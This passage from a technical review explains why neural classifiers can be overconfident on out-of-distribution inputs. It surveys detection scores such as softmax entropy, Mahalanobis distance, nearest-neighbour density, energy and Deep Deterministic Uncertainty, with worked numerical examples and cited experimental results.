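The fixed value that uncertainty approaches far from the data can still be high. Suppose five networks are each nearly certain about a distant input. If all five choose the same class, the mutual information is about 0. If three choose one class and two the other, it is about 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. Under the theorem, uncertainty cannot keep rising with distance, but an ensemble may still flag the input if its members happen to disagree. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot detect OOD inputs reliably, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves.

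Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on the two-moons data support a weaker conclusion. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble did badly far from the crescents, as in other tests on these data, with large regions of constant uncertainty. An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, had this problem much less. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the final value depends on the diversity of the members.

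One can also choose the method so that the fixed value lies below 1. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig replace trained weights with a normal distribution around them, which amounts to averaging over infinitely many networks. Doing this for only part of the network is enough. For two classes, a standard approximation gives log-odds of

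$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the log-odds across those networks. Far out, the mean grows in proportion to $\alpha$, but so does the standard deviation, and the ratio levels off. If both equal $0.5\alpha$, the confidence tends to 0.83. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same researchers point out that this limit is below 1 but not necessarily uniform.

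### An extra class with a guarantee

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, give the classifier an extra class for OOD inputs. Adding a class with an ordinary linear logit would not be enough, because Hein and colleagues' theorem still applies and the class whose probability tends to 1 may be one of the original ones. The extra logit therefore uses the squares of the features $z_i$:

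$$s_{K+1} = \sum_i u_i z_i^2 + b_{K+1}, \qquad u_i > 0$$

An ordinary logit grows at most in proportion to the length of the feature vector. The extra logit grows with the square of that length, because all the weights $u_i$ are positive, so it eventually exceeds the others if the length grows without bound. Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any feature extractor, the probability of an original class does not tend to 1 along any ray. For ReLU networks, they prove under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues that the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction.

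This design can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For the hasty stroke, the digits 1 and 7 should share the probability, while for the shoe, the probability should go to the extra class. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit. Suppose a single feature equals $\alpha$, the leading logit is $0.5\alpha$, its rival stays at 0 and the extra logit is $0.01\alpha^2 - 5$. The extra logit doesn't overtake the leading one until $\alpha \approx 58.5$. At $\alpha = 40$, the leading class still has a probability of 0.9999, higher than at $\alpha = 10$.

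Rashid and colleagues tested this on random noise images multiplied by 10,000. They trained networks on five image collections, with 300,000 additional assorted images as examples of the extra class. The FPR@95 was zero for all five, compared with 99.4% to 100% for ordinary networks scored by softmax confidence. A density fitted to the ordinary networks' features also gave an FPR@95 of zero.

The squares made little difference on less extreme inputs. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on six OOD sets, two of them noise. The average FPR@95 was 51.1% for the standard network, 6.0% with the squared logit, and 5.7% with an ordinary extra class trained on the same additional images. Most of the improvement therefore came from having an extra class and examples to train it on.

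*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) obtains a similar guarantee with a second ReLU network that classifies inputs as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. The combined confidence of the two networks provably falls as the input moves away from the training data.

### Layer normalization and bounded pixels

Many current networks use layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size for each input. Rashid and colleagues observe that this keeps the logits bounded, so the network's confidence cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalization does not bound the logits, because it uses scaling constants fitted to the training data, and a distant input can still produce huge activations.

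Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study the same effect in networks that predict a number. They show that for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. In their experiments on one-dimensional data, a ReLU network with two layers of 128 units continued the trend at the edge of the data, while versions with layer normalization soon levelled off. The guarantee depends on how training selects the weights, since they also prove that some weights that minimize a normalized network's training loss can give arbitrarily large outputs.

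Layer normalization bounds the logits, so confidence no longer tends to 1 far from the data, but it can still be very high. With two classes, a logit gap of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995.

Images raise a similar objection, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and no image can move infinitely far from the training set. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. To test whether these limits help, they took the multiplied noise images described above and set every value over 1 back to 1. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images still got a confidence above 95%. The images are odd, though. At the median multiplication factor for CIFAR-10, 8.1, about 88% of the values exceed 1 before they are reset, which leaves a nearly white picture with dark specks.

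In a second test, Hein and colleagues started from smoothed noise images and searched for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel that would raise the network's confidence. The average confidence on the resulting images reached 1.000 for all four training datasets. The AUROC for telling these images from real ones was at most 3.5%, far below chance, because the network was usually more confident about the noise than about the real images.

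Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, makes a related argument about feature space. The final layer is linear, so the gap between two classes equals the distance from their boundary multiplied by $\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$, the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If $\rho$ is the smallest such length over all pairs of classes, then a feature vector at least $\delta$ away from every decision boundary gets a confidence of at least

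$$\frac{e^{\rho\delta}}{e^{\rho\delta} + K - 1}$$

For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, $\rho$ was 0.876, so any feature vector more than 5.07 units from every boundary has a confidence of at least 90%, whether or not it resembles any training example. The smallest convex region containing all the training features was 10.4 units across, while the box that Yousefzadeh uses as the limit of the feature space was 110 units across. Even with bounded pixels, then, the classifier can be confident far from the training features. But the box also contains many feature vectors that no image would produce, so its size does not show how often real images fall in the confident regions.

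## How deep image classifiers respond to unfamiliar inputs

Softmax confidence detects OOD images fairly well in practice, though it should be nearly useless for this if confidence always rises far from the data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) collected published results in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* and found AUROCs between 75% and 99%, well above chance. Methods built specifically to capture OOD uncertainty typically added only one to five points.

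One explanation is that training arranges the classes so that a large part of feature space counts as uncertain, and deep networks tend to map unfamiliar images there.

### Where an unfamiliar input has to land

Pearce and colleagues define the region of feature space in which a score correctly flags an OOD input. With the usual threshold, this region contains the feature vectors that are more uncertain, by that score, than 95% of the training data.

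Softmax confidence and softmax entropy flag inputs near the decision boundaries. With two classes and opposite weight vectors, the flagged region is a slab between two planes parallel to the boundary, and an OOD input is flagged only if it lies closer to the boundary than 95% of the training inputs. Feature density flags everything outside the training clusters. If the plane of the two Gaussian classes were a feature space, softmax confidence would flag a strip extending about 0.43 to either side of the boundary. A density score that also flags 5% of ID inputs would flag the point (10, 0), which lies far outside that strip.

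In a classifier trained on digits, softmax confidence can identify a shoe as unfamiliar only if the shoe's feature vector happens to fall between the digit clusters. The size of that region depends on how far apart the classes are.

### Evenly spaced classes

Training adjusts the feature extractor and the final layer together, so it can move the clusters as well as the boundaries. The cross-entropy loss falls as the clusters become tighter and move farther apart. Pearce and colleagues work out the best arrangement for an idealized case, with equally common classes, normally distributed features, class means of a fixed length and at least $K-1$ features for $K$ classes. With a penalty on large weights, the loss is lowest when all the offsets $b_k$ are zero and each cluster has shrunk to a point in the direction of its own weight vector. The weight vectors then have equal lengths, and the angle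 $\theta$ between any two of them satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{-1}{K-1}$$

The formula follows from evenly spread vectors adding up to zero. If each of the $K$ vectors has length $c$, the squared length of their sum is $Kc^2 + K(K-1)c^2\cos\theta$, and setting this to zero gives the cosine. With two classes, the vectors point in opposite directions. With three they are 120 degrees apart, with ten about 96 degrees apart, and with a thousand almost at right angles.

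Trained networks come fairly close to this arrangement. Pearce and colleagues examined the final layers of small networks trained on MNIST and of the convolutional networks ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and EfficientNetB0, trained on ImageNet. The offsets were small, the weight vectors had similar lengths, and the angles were close to the formula. The match was looser with many classes, because related classes such as dog breeds share features, so their weight vectors point in somewhat similar directions.

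Even spacing helps because the weight vectors sum to zero, and so do the cosines between any feature vector and the weight vectors. A feature vector that turns away from its nearest class must therefore turn towards at least one other. Pearce and colleagues prove that turning away from the nearest class always lowers the confidence when there are two, three or very many classes.

When the class weight vectors are unevenly spaced, turning a feature vector away from the predicted class's weight vector can raise the confidence. Suppose three classes have the weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The feature vector (1, 0) points in the same direction as the third and gets a confidence of 0.665. Turning it to (0.9, −0.44), which has practically the same length, moves it away from both the third and the first weight vectors, and the confidence rises to about 0.70.

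To test whether spacing matters, Pearce and colleagues fixed the final-layer weight vectors of a small convolutional network in different arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three MNIST digits. With Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data, the AUROC was 98.9% for evenly spaced weights and 98.6% for ordinary trainable weights, but only 69.5% to 73.6% for three uneven arrangements. The difference did not show up in accuracy on the digits, which was between 99.2% and 99.6% for every network. The training loss was at least five times higher for the uneven arrangements, so ordinary training should tend to avoid them.

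### Short feature vectors at unusual angles

Even spacing of the classes in the final layer is not enough to produce low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained a shallow network on three classes of two-dimensional points, and distant points still landed in confident regions even though the final layer was well arranged. Their deeper network, trained on three digits, gave low confidence on pictures of clothing, so the difference must come from what the feature extractor does with the input.

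Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture. Each filter responds most strongly to patches that match its weights, and training shapes the later filters to detect features that distinguish the classes. In a network trained on digits, an image of a shoe tends to produce weak activations because it contains few of the strokes the filters respond to. Those strokes also rarely occur in the combinations found in digits, so the feature vector tends to be short and point in an unusual direction.

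Ignoring the offsets, a logit depends on the length of the feature vector and on the angle $\theta_k$ between the vector and the class's weights:

$$s_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

The length $\lVert z \rVert$ of the feature vector multiplies every logit, so halving it has the same effect as temperature scaling with $T = 2$. Unlike $T$, which is the same for every input, feature length varies between inputs, so it can separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

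Pearce and colleagues found that, in ResNet-18 networks trained on five image collections, OOD images tended to have shorter feature vectors and a lower maximum cosine than in-distribution images. The effect also seems to depend on depth. When they added convolutional layers to networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, accuracy soon levelled off, but the AUROC for telling the two collections apart kept improving.

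They also ran a test that did not rely on a second dataset. They trained a network on MNIST digits shrunk to 9×9 pixels, with each pixel either black or white. There are $2^{81}$ such images, about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. They drew $2^{27}$ of them at random, roughly 134 million, which the paper rounds to 100 million, and looked at the five that got the highest confidence for each digit. All were noisy but contained something reminiscent of the digit.

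This supports the filtering explanation, though it rests on judging a handful of extreme cases by eye. The test shows which random images get the highest confidence, but not how many get high confidence. It also doesn't cover images found by deliberate search, such as the altered noise that Hein and colleagues used. Pearce and colleagues explicitly leave adversarial inputs aside.

They argue that two-dimensional examples mislead for the same reason. A network that receives only two coordinates has few features to extract, and the easiest way to make an outlier is to multiply a training point by a large number. This is the one operation that reliably lengthens a ReLU network's feature vector, but unfamiliar photographs are not familiar ones multiplied by a large number.

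### A simplified formula

Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula. They assume evenly spaced weight vectors and a cosine of exactly $-1/(K-1)$ with every class except the leading one. The confidence is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\, e^{-\lVert z \rVert \left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta_{\max}\right)}}$$

where $\cos\theta_{\max}$ is the cosine with the leading class. They drop the length of the weight vectors, which changes the values but not their order, so the formula is useful for comparing inputs and does not predict any particular network's output.

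With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 that points exactly in the direction of its class has an exponent of $-10 \times (0.111 + 1) = -11.1$, which gives a confidence of 0.9999. A vector of length 3 with a cosine of 0.5 has an exponent of $-3 \times (0.111 + 0.5) = -1.83$, which gives a confidence of 0.41.

| Length | Largest cosine | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
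| 3 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.99996 |

The last row shows the failure from the previous section. An unfamiliar input with a long enough feature vector gets higher confidence than a typical training input, no matter how unusual the vector's angle is.

The formula somewhat overstates the confidence of OOD inputs because its assumption about the other classes is not quite consistent. With even spacing, the ten cosines must sum to zero, so if the largest is 0.5, the other nine average −0.056, not −0.111. Using −0.056 for all nine lowers the confidence from 0.41 to 0.37, and any uneven split among them lowers it further. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that OOD images have a lower top logit than ID images and higher logits for the remaining classes, both for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and for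 a large pretrained model with ImageNet as the ID data.

At length zero, the formula gives $1/K$, a uniform guess. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports similar behavior in trained networks. As inputs move further from the training distribution, predictions often approach a constant, roughly the best prediction possible without using the input. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), this result covers eight datasets with shifted inputs, and both convolutional and transformer networks.

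Without using the input, a classifier's best prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. This prediction is cautious only when the classes are about equally common. If 95% of the scans used to train a medical classifier came from healthy patients, and an unfamiliar scan made the network fall back on this constant prediction, it would label the scan "healthy" with a confidence of 0.95. *Exactness at Inference* makes the related, more general point that plausible constants attract less suspicion than visibly extreme predictions.

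### Three ways for softmax confidence to fail

Pearce and colleagues estimate how much each of several problems reduces OOD detection performance. One is saturation, where confidence can round to exactly 1 for both ID and OOD inputs, so they can't be ranked. Shrinking the logits before computing the entropy fixes this.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can also land in confident regions far from the decision boundary. Ambiguous in-distribution inputs, such as a hastily drawn stroke, take up the low-confidence region and leave less of it for flagging OOD inputs. Feature density avoids both problems.

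The remaining problem is feature overlap, in which the network maps an OOD input and a training input to the same point in feature space. No score computed from the features alone can then tell them apart. In one example, a network trained on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots, consistently mapped MNIST digits into the ankle-boot cluster.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on each of five datasets, with the other four as OOD data. The estimates are differences in AUROC. The gain from shrinking the logits measures saturation, and the further gain from replacing entropy with feature density measures extrapolation and ambiguity. The remaining gap between the density score's AUROC and 100% is counted as overlap.

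| Trained on | Softmax entropy, AUROC | Feature density, AUROC | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The paper prints the CIFAR-10 overlap as 0.7, which must be a misprint for 10.7, because the density score of 89.3% leaves 10.7 points and the average of 7.4 is correct only with that figure. Saturation did no harm in these networks.

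Pearce and colleagues conclude that, on average, overlap does more damage than extrapolation, contrary to the common view. But on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, extrapolation and ambiguity do about six times as much damage as overlap, and overlap does more only on the three datasets of colour photographs. The conclusion seems to hold for harder tasks, where the network has to discard more of the image.

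The overlap column also depends on the quality of the density estimate, a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the features. Errors that a better estimate could have avoided still count as overlap. But the estimate's settings were chosen by the AUROC they produced, so the density score benefited from the OOD data, which makes overlap look smaller. These biases work in opposite directions, and the experiment doesn't show which is larger. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the second problem is unavoidable because the best distance measure depends on the OOD data.

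The losses almost vanished when the researchers fine-tuned a different network, EfficientNetB1 pretrained on ImageNet, on one of five collections (satellite images, tissue slides, pets, flowers or beans) and used the other four as OOD data. Softmax entropy averaged 99.5% and feature density 100.0%. The researchers credit pretraining, which may well be right, since a network that has learned to recognize a thousand kinds of object keeps more information about a picture. But the architecture and all the datasets also changed, and a satellite image is easy to tell from a cat, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of easier comparisons.

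### How far the result reaches

Pearce and colleagues limit their claims to one kind of test, in which the ID data contain little ambiguity and the OOD data come from an arbitrarily chosen, unrelated dataset. Softmax confidence may do worse on other kinds of OOD input. They also do not claim that the probabilities are calibrated.

The first condition explains most of Pearce and colleagues' disagreement with Mukhoti and colleagues, who argue that softmax entropy cannot measure epistemic uncertainty. Pearce and colleagues got an AUROC of around 94% when they used softmax confidence to tell ordinary MNIST digits from clothing. Mukhoti and colleagues got 84% on Dirty-MNIST, which includes ambiguous digits. Pearce and colleagues regard the two papers as complementary. They accept that entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty and that ensemble members will give an OOD input very different entropies,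 but they still expect the members' average entropy to be higher for OOD inputs.

They add that anyone can check for ambiguity by looking at training and test accuracy, but this check is imprecise. In the example of twenty digits and five shoes, three ambiguous digits raised FPR@95 from zero to 60%, but a classifier that got one of those three wrong would still have an accuracy of 95%.

### Neural collapse

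In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, a pattern that emerges when training continues long after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training data. Liu and Qin (2023) list its four parts in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*. The features within each class converge to the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and evenly spaced. Each weight vector lines up with the mean of its class, and the network comes to assign each input to the nearest class mean. This is essentially the arrangement that Pearce and colleagues derived as optimal, and most networks approach it without reaching it.

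Liu and Qin use it to explain why OOD feature vectors are often short. Class means that are evenly spaced and far apart must also lie far from the origin, so training pushes the features of familiar images outwards. It does nothing of the kind for images it never uses. Their detector scores an input by the direction of its feature vector and adds a term for its length:

$$\cos(w_c,\, z - \mu)\,\lVert w_c \rVert + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1$$

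Here $c$ is the predicted class, $\mu$ is the average feature vector of the training data, $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the features, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the length term.

How much the length term helps depends on the task. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, it raised the average AUROC over five OOD sets from 84.4% to 88.6%. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 90.5% with or without it. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the same difference between the datasets. The feature vector's direction is often sufficient on CIFAR-10, where very long vectors mainly add overconfident noise, while ImageNet classes vary more internally and length carries useful detail.

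### Are unfamiliar feature vectors really shorter?

In line with the general pattern, *DAVIS* (2026) found that the mean, spread and maximum of the activations were higher for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution images in most features. The maximum separated the two better than the mean did.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, dispute that unfamiliar inputs generally produce shorter feature vectors. They argue that the evidence for this comes mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. In modern ImageNet classifiers, vector length can vary widely within and between in-distribution classes, so a short vector need not come from an unfamiliar input.

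They also found that Mahalanobis distance, computed with a single estimate of spread for all classes, can miss OOD inputs that have short feature vectors. In SwinV2-B, a large transformer-based classifier, this distance rose and fell with the length of the feature vector for both ID and OOD images. An image with a short feature vector therefore got a low distance, as a familiar image would, although by the formula above a short vector should lower softmax confidence. Plain black or single-colour images often passed as ID because they produce weak activations and so have short feature vectors.

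Dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the distance largely removed the problem. Averaged over five OOD sets, the FPR@95 of SwinV2-B fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and the change helped all but three of them. Softmax confidence averaged 52.7% on the same test.

This result also weakens Pearce and colleagues' estimate of overlap. With the same network and features, the original distance score wrongly accepted many images that the rescaled score rejected. Pearce's subtraction method would have counted those errors as overlap, although the features contained enough information to avoid them.

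### Does collapse help or hurt?

Tighter clusters leave more empty space for unfamiliar inputs to fall into, which suggests that collapse should help detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers were better at detecting OOD images (correlation 0.77) but worse as starting points for learning new classes (correlation −0.60). Both figures compare layers of the same network, so depth may explain some of the effect.

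They address this by using different layers for the two tasks. An extra training term keeps the main part of the network from collapsing, and an added block with fixed, evenly spaced directions encourages collapse just before the final layer, where detection takes place.

Papers disagree on whether neural collapse helps or hurts OOD detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues for the observation that nearly collapsed features make OOD inputs harder to separate, while Harun and colleagues cite work by Haas and colleagues as evidence that collapse helps. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the compression that comes with collapse causes detectors to miss OOD images with very simple structure.

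Collapse can make OOD images either harder or easier to detect. It removes variation that does not help distinguish the training classes, so an OOD image that differs from the training images mainly in that variation will land inside a tight cluster, like the digits among the ankle boots. An image that activates a new mixture of class features will land between the clusters, and is easier to spot when the clusters are tight. Which case is more common depends on the OOD images and on how much the network discards before its final layer.

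## Adding a second score from feature distance or density

A detector can identify an image whose feature vector $z$ lies away from every cluster by measuring the distance from $z$ to the feature vectors of the training images. The classifier already computes $z$ to produce the logits, so a distance or density score requires no second network and little extra computation. Softmax entropy can then be used for boundary uncertainty alone.

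### Mahalanobis distance

The training images of class $k$ form a cloud of feature vectors with mean $\mu_k$. Ordinary distance to the mean is a poor measure of membership if the cloud is long in one direction and thin in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary, separately and together:

$$d_k(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)}$$

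Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 3 along one axis, 0.5 along another, and no correlation between them. A vector 3 units from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies along the first axis and 6 if it lies along the second.

In 2018 Lee and colleagues proposed the distance to the nearest class, $\min_k d_k(z)$, as an OOD score, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. If the classes are normally distributed with that covariance, the log density of $z$ under class $k$ is $-d_k^2/2$ plus a constant, so the nearest class is also the one with the highest density. In the two-Gaussian example, where the variance is 1 in every direction, the score is 0 at (2, 0), 2 at (0, 0), 8 at (10, 0) and about 10.2 at (0, 10). Both far points score higher than both ordinary ones, a ranking that softmax confidence could not produce.

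Trained features are rarely so tidy. In *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on two half-moons and placed three clusters of OOD points around them. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the mean and covariance of all the training features, detected only the farthest cluster. Softmax confidence detected only the points on or near the decision boundary.

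Their remedy is to flag an input if its softmax entropy is above one threshold or its highest class density is below another. With thresholds that accept 95% of the ID points, softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance together caught 62.7% of the OOD points. Another pair of scores, one for each kind of uncertainty, caught 95.9%, and all four together caught 99.5%. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, all four scores together rejected 83.2% of photographs of house numbers, against 53.2% for Mahalanobis distance alone and 32.5% for softmax confidence alone. The weights of the individual scores were set using a small sample of ID and OOD images, which gave the combination some advantage.

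Kaur and colleagues treat both kinds of uncertainty as evidence that an input is OOD. Such a detector would flag the hasty stroke and the shoe in the same way, without showing which kind of uncertainty caused the flag.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

A detector can also skip the assumption that classes are elliptical clouds and measure the distance $r_k(z)$ from $z$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training features. Here $k$ is a count of neighbours, for example 50. The same distance gives an estimate of the density. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, write it as

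$$\hat f(z) = \frac{k}{n\, V(r_k(z))}, \qquad V(r) = c_d\, r^d$$

where $n$ is the number of training vectors, $d$ the number of features and $V(r)$ the volume of a ball of radius $r$. The ball grows until it holds $k$ training vectors, so it is small where they are crowded and large where they are sparse.

With 10,000 points from the two Gaussian classes and $k = 50$, the radius is about 0.14 at (2, 0), 0.27 at (0, 0), 5.7 at (10, 0) and 7.7 at (0, 10). The estimated density at (10, 0) is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, while the true density is around $10^{-15}$, because the ball must extend back to the cluster to contain 50 points. The estimate still ranks the four points correctly, and AUROC depends only on the ranking.

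In a space of several hundred features, the density estimate is too sensitive to the radius to use directly. With 512 features, a 1% increase in the radius divides the estimate by about 160. Detectors therefore use the distance or the logarithm of the density. They also have to store the training set's feature vectors, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs only the class means and one matrix.

### The energy score

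The energy score uses only the logits, so it needs no stored information about the training set:

$$E(x) = -T \ln \sum_k e^{s_k/T}$$

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposes flagging an input as OOD when $-E(x)$ is below a threshold. At $T = 1$, $-E$ is the logarithm of the sum that Grathwohl and colleagues trained to match the input density. The classifier here is an ordinary one. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests OOD detectors on plant diseases, applies the score to an already trained network by using it in place of softmax confidence.

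Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities. The clear 7, with logits of 8 for class 7, 2 for class 1 and 0 for the rest, has a confidence of 0.995 and a negative energy of 8.0. An image whose logits are all lower by 6 has the same confidence but a negative energy of 2.0.

$-E$ should be high on familiar inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that cross-entropy training tends to push the energy of training data down. In one gradient step applied directly to the logits, the correct logit rises in proportion to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, and every other logit falls in proportion to its own probability. Together these changes raise $-E$ whenever $p_y$ is above one half. This holds for the training images, but nothing in ordinary training pushes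 $-E$ down anywhere else.

The score can fail badly far from the data. With $K$ classes and $T = 1$, $-E$ exceeds the largest logit by between 0 and $\ln K$. Along a ray in a ReLU network, every logit eventually changes linearly with distance. If the final layer's weight vectors sum to zero, as in the evenly spaced arrangement, the slopes of the logits also sum to zero, so at least one slope is positive unless all are zero. When one is positive, the largest logit and $-E$ grow without limit, so inputs farther along the ray get scores that indicate greater familiarity.

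In the two-Gaussian example, the negative energy is 4 at (2, 0) and 20 at (10, 0). It is 0.69 at both (0, 0) and (0, 10), so the score does not distinguish an ambiguous input from one in an empty region either.

*FEVER-OOD* (2024) examines weaknesses of the energy score, including one that arises because a network usually has more features than classes. A network with 512 features and ten classes has at least 502 independent directions in feature space that leave every logit unchanged. Moving a feature vector far along any of these directions doesn't change its energy, but it increases both its Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances.

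### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues' Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) takes boundary uncertainty from the softmax and OOD uncertainty from feature density. It first trains a network with ordinary cross-entropy. The network's residual connections and spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input, are meant to prevent feature collapse.

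After training, the images go through the finished network once more. For each class $k$, DDU computes the mean $\mu_k$ of the feature vectors, their covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ and the share $\pi_k$ of training images in the class. These define a mixture of normal distributions, one per class:

$$q(z) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

This requires no further training or OOD examples. A new image then needs only one pass through the network, which gives the feature vector, its density $q(z)$ and the softmax entropy.

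DDU checks the density first. If it is low, DDU labels the image OOD and ignores the softmax entropy, because the entropy of an OOD input can take any value. If the density is high, low softmax entropy indicates a clear image and high entropy an ambiguous one. One can set the density threshold from the training data alone, for example so that about 99% of the training images pass. The shoe should fail the density test, and the hasty stroke should pass it but have high entropy.

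This is Dubuisson and Masson's pair of tests from 1993, except that the density is computed on features instead of inputs and the class probabilities come from a network. Temperature scaling can correct those probabilities after training without changing the density.

Estimating a full covariance matrix for every class takes a lot of data. The Wide-ResNet that Mukhoti and colleagues use for most of their tests has 640 features, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so the raw covariance matrix has no inverse and an implementation has to add something to it. One of their checks probably shows the problem. They trained a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST. The average log density of the test images was about $-3 \times 10^{14}$ with 1% of the data (roughly 120 images per class), $-8 \times 10^{13}$ with 2% (roughly 240) and $-1{,}279$ with 10%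 (about 1,200). Only the 10% subset has more images per class than the network has features.

That check tested whether density behaves as epistemic uncertainty should. Density did rise with more training data, while the average softmax entropy stayed between 0.66 and 0.83. Mukhoti and colleagues also report that negative log density correlates with an ensemble's mutual information, at 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Three pairs of averages, one per training-set size, are enough to reproduce each correlation, so the correlations are weak evidence about individual images.

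### Why one mixture cannot do both jobs

The mixture also gives class probabilities, by Bayes' rule, so the softmax may look redundant. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that it is not, because the best mixture for predicting labels is generally a different one from the best mixture for describing the density. They call this the objective mismatch. The loss for a labelled feature vector has two parts:

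$$-\ln q(y, z) = -\ln q(y \mid z) - \ln q(z)$$

The first part measures how well the mixture predicts the label, and the second how well it describes the density. Fitting the mixture with the mean and covariance of each class minimizes their sum. At that minimum the slopes of the two parts cancel, so unless both slopes are zero, some small changes to the mixture improve one part and worsen the other.

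Label noise makes the conflict easy to see. Suppose a single feature has two narrow clusters, centred at 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Class A belongs to the first and class B to the second, but 4% of the labels in each cluster are wrong, so the correct probability of A at 0 is 0.96. If we model each class with one normal distribution, centred at 0 for A and 10 for B, standard deviations of 1 make the mixture fit the density very well, but the probability of A at 0 comes out as 1 to more than twenty decimal places. The standard deviations have to widen to about 4 to bring that probability down to 0.96. The mixture's density at 5, where there are practically no data, is then 0.045, almost as high as the 0.052 at the centre of each cluster.

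Computing each class's mean and variance from the noisy data fits neither the density nor the label probabilities well. The standard deviations come out at 2.2, which is too wide for the density, and the probability of A at 0 comes out at 0.9999, which is too high. A softmax layer avoids this problem because it fits only the label probabilities.

In practice the mismatch hardly affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, labels from the mixture were right 95.88% of the time and labels from the softmax 95.97%. The mixture had a higher calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, at 4.1% compared with 2.2% for the softmax. The mixture and the softmax would agree if the classes formed perfectly separate clusters, but ambiguous data prevent that.

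### What density leaves out

Entropy is still needed alongside feature density, because density cannot separate ambiguous ID inputs from clear ones. In the two-Gaussian example, the density is about 0.022 both at (0, 0), where the two classes are equally likely, and at (3.6, 0), on the far side of the right-hand class, where that class has probability 0.9999995. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the densities of clear and ambiguous digits also overlapped in trained networks.

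A single distance-based score can also lead to the opposite error, making an ambiguous input look unfamiliar. DUQ, an earlier method, gives each class a centre in feature space and uses a certainty score that decays exponentially with distance from the nearest centre. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous digit halfway between two centres is far from both, so DUQ gives it much the same uncertainty as an input far from every centre.

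### Results on Dirty-MNIST

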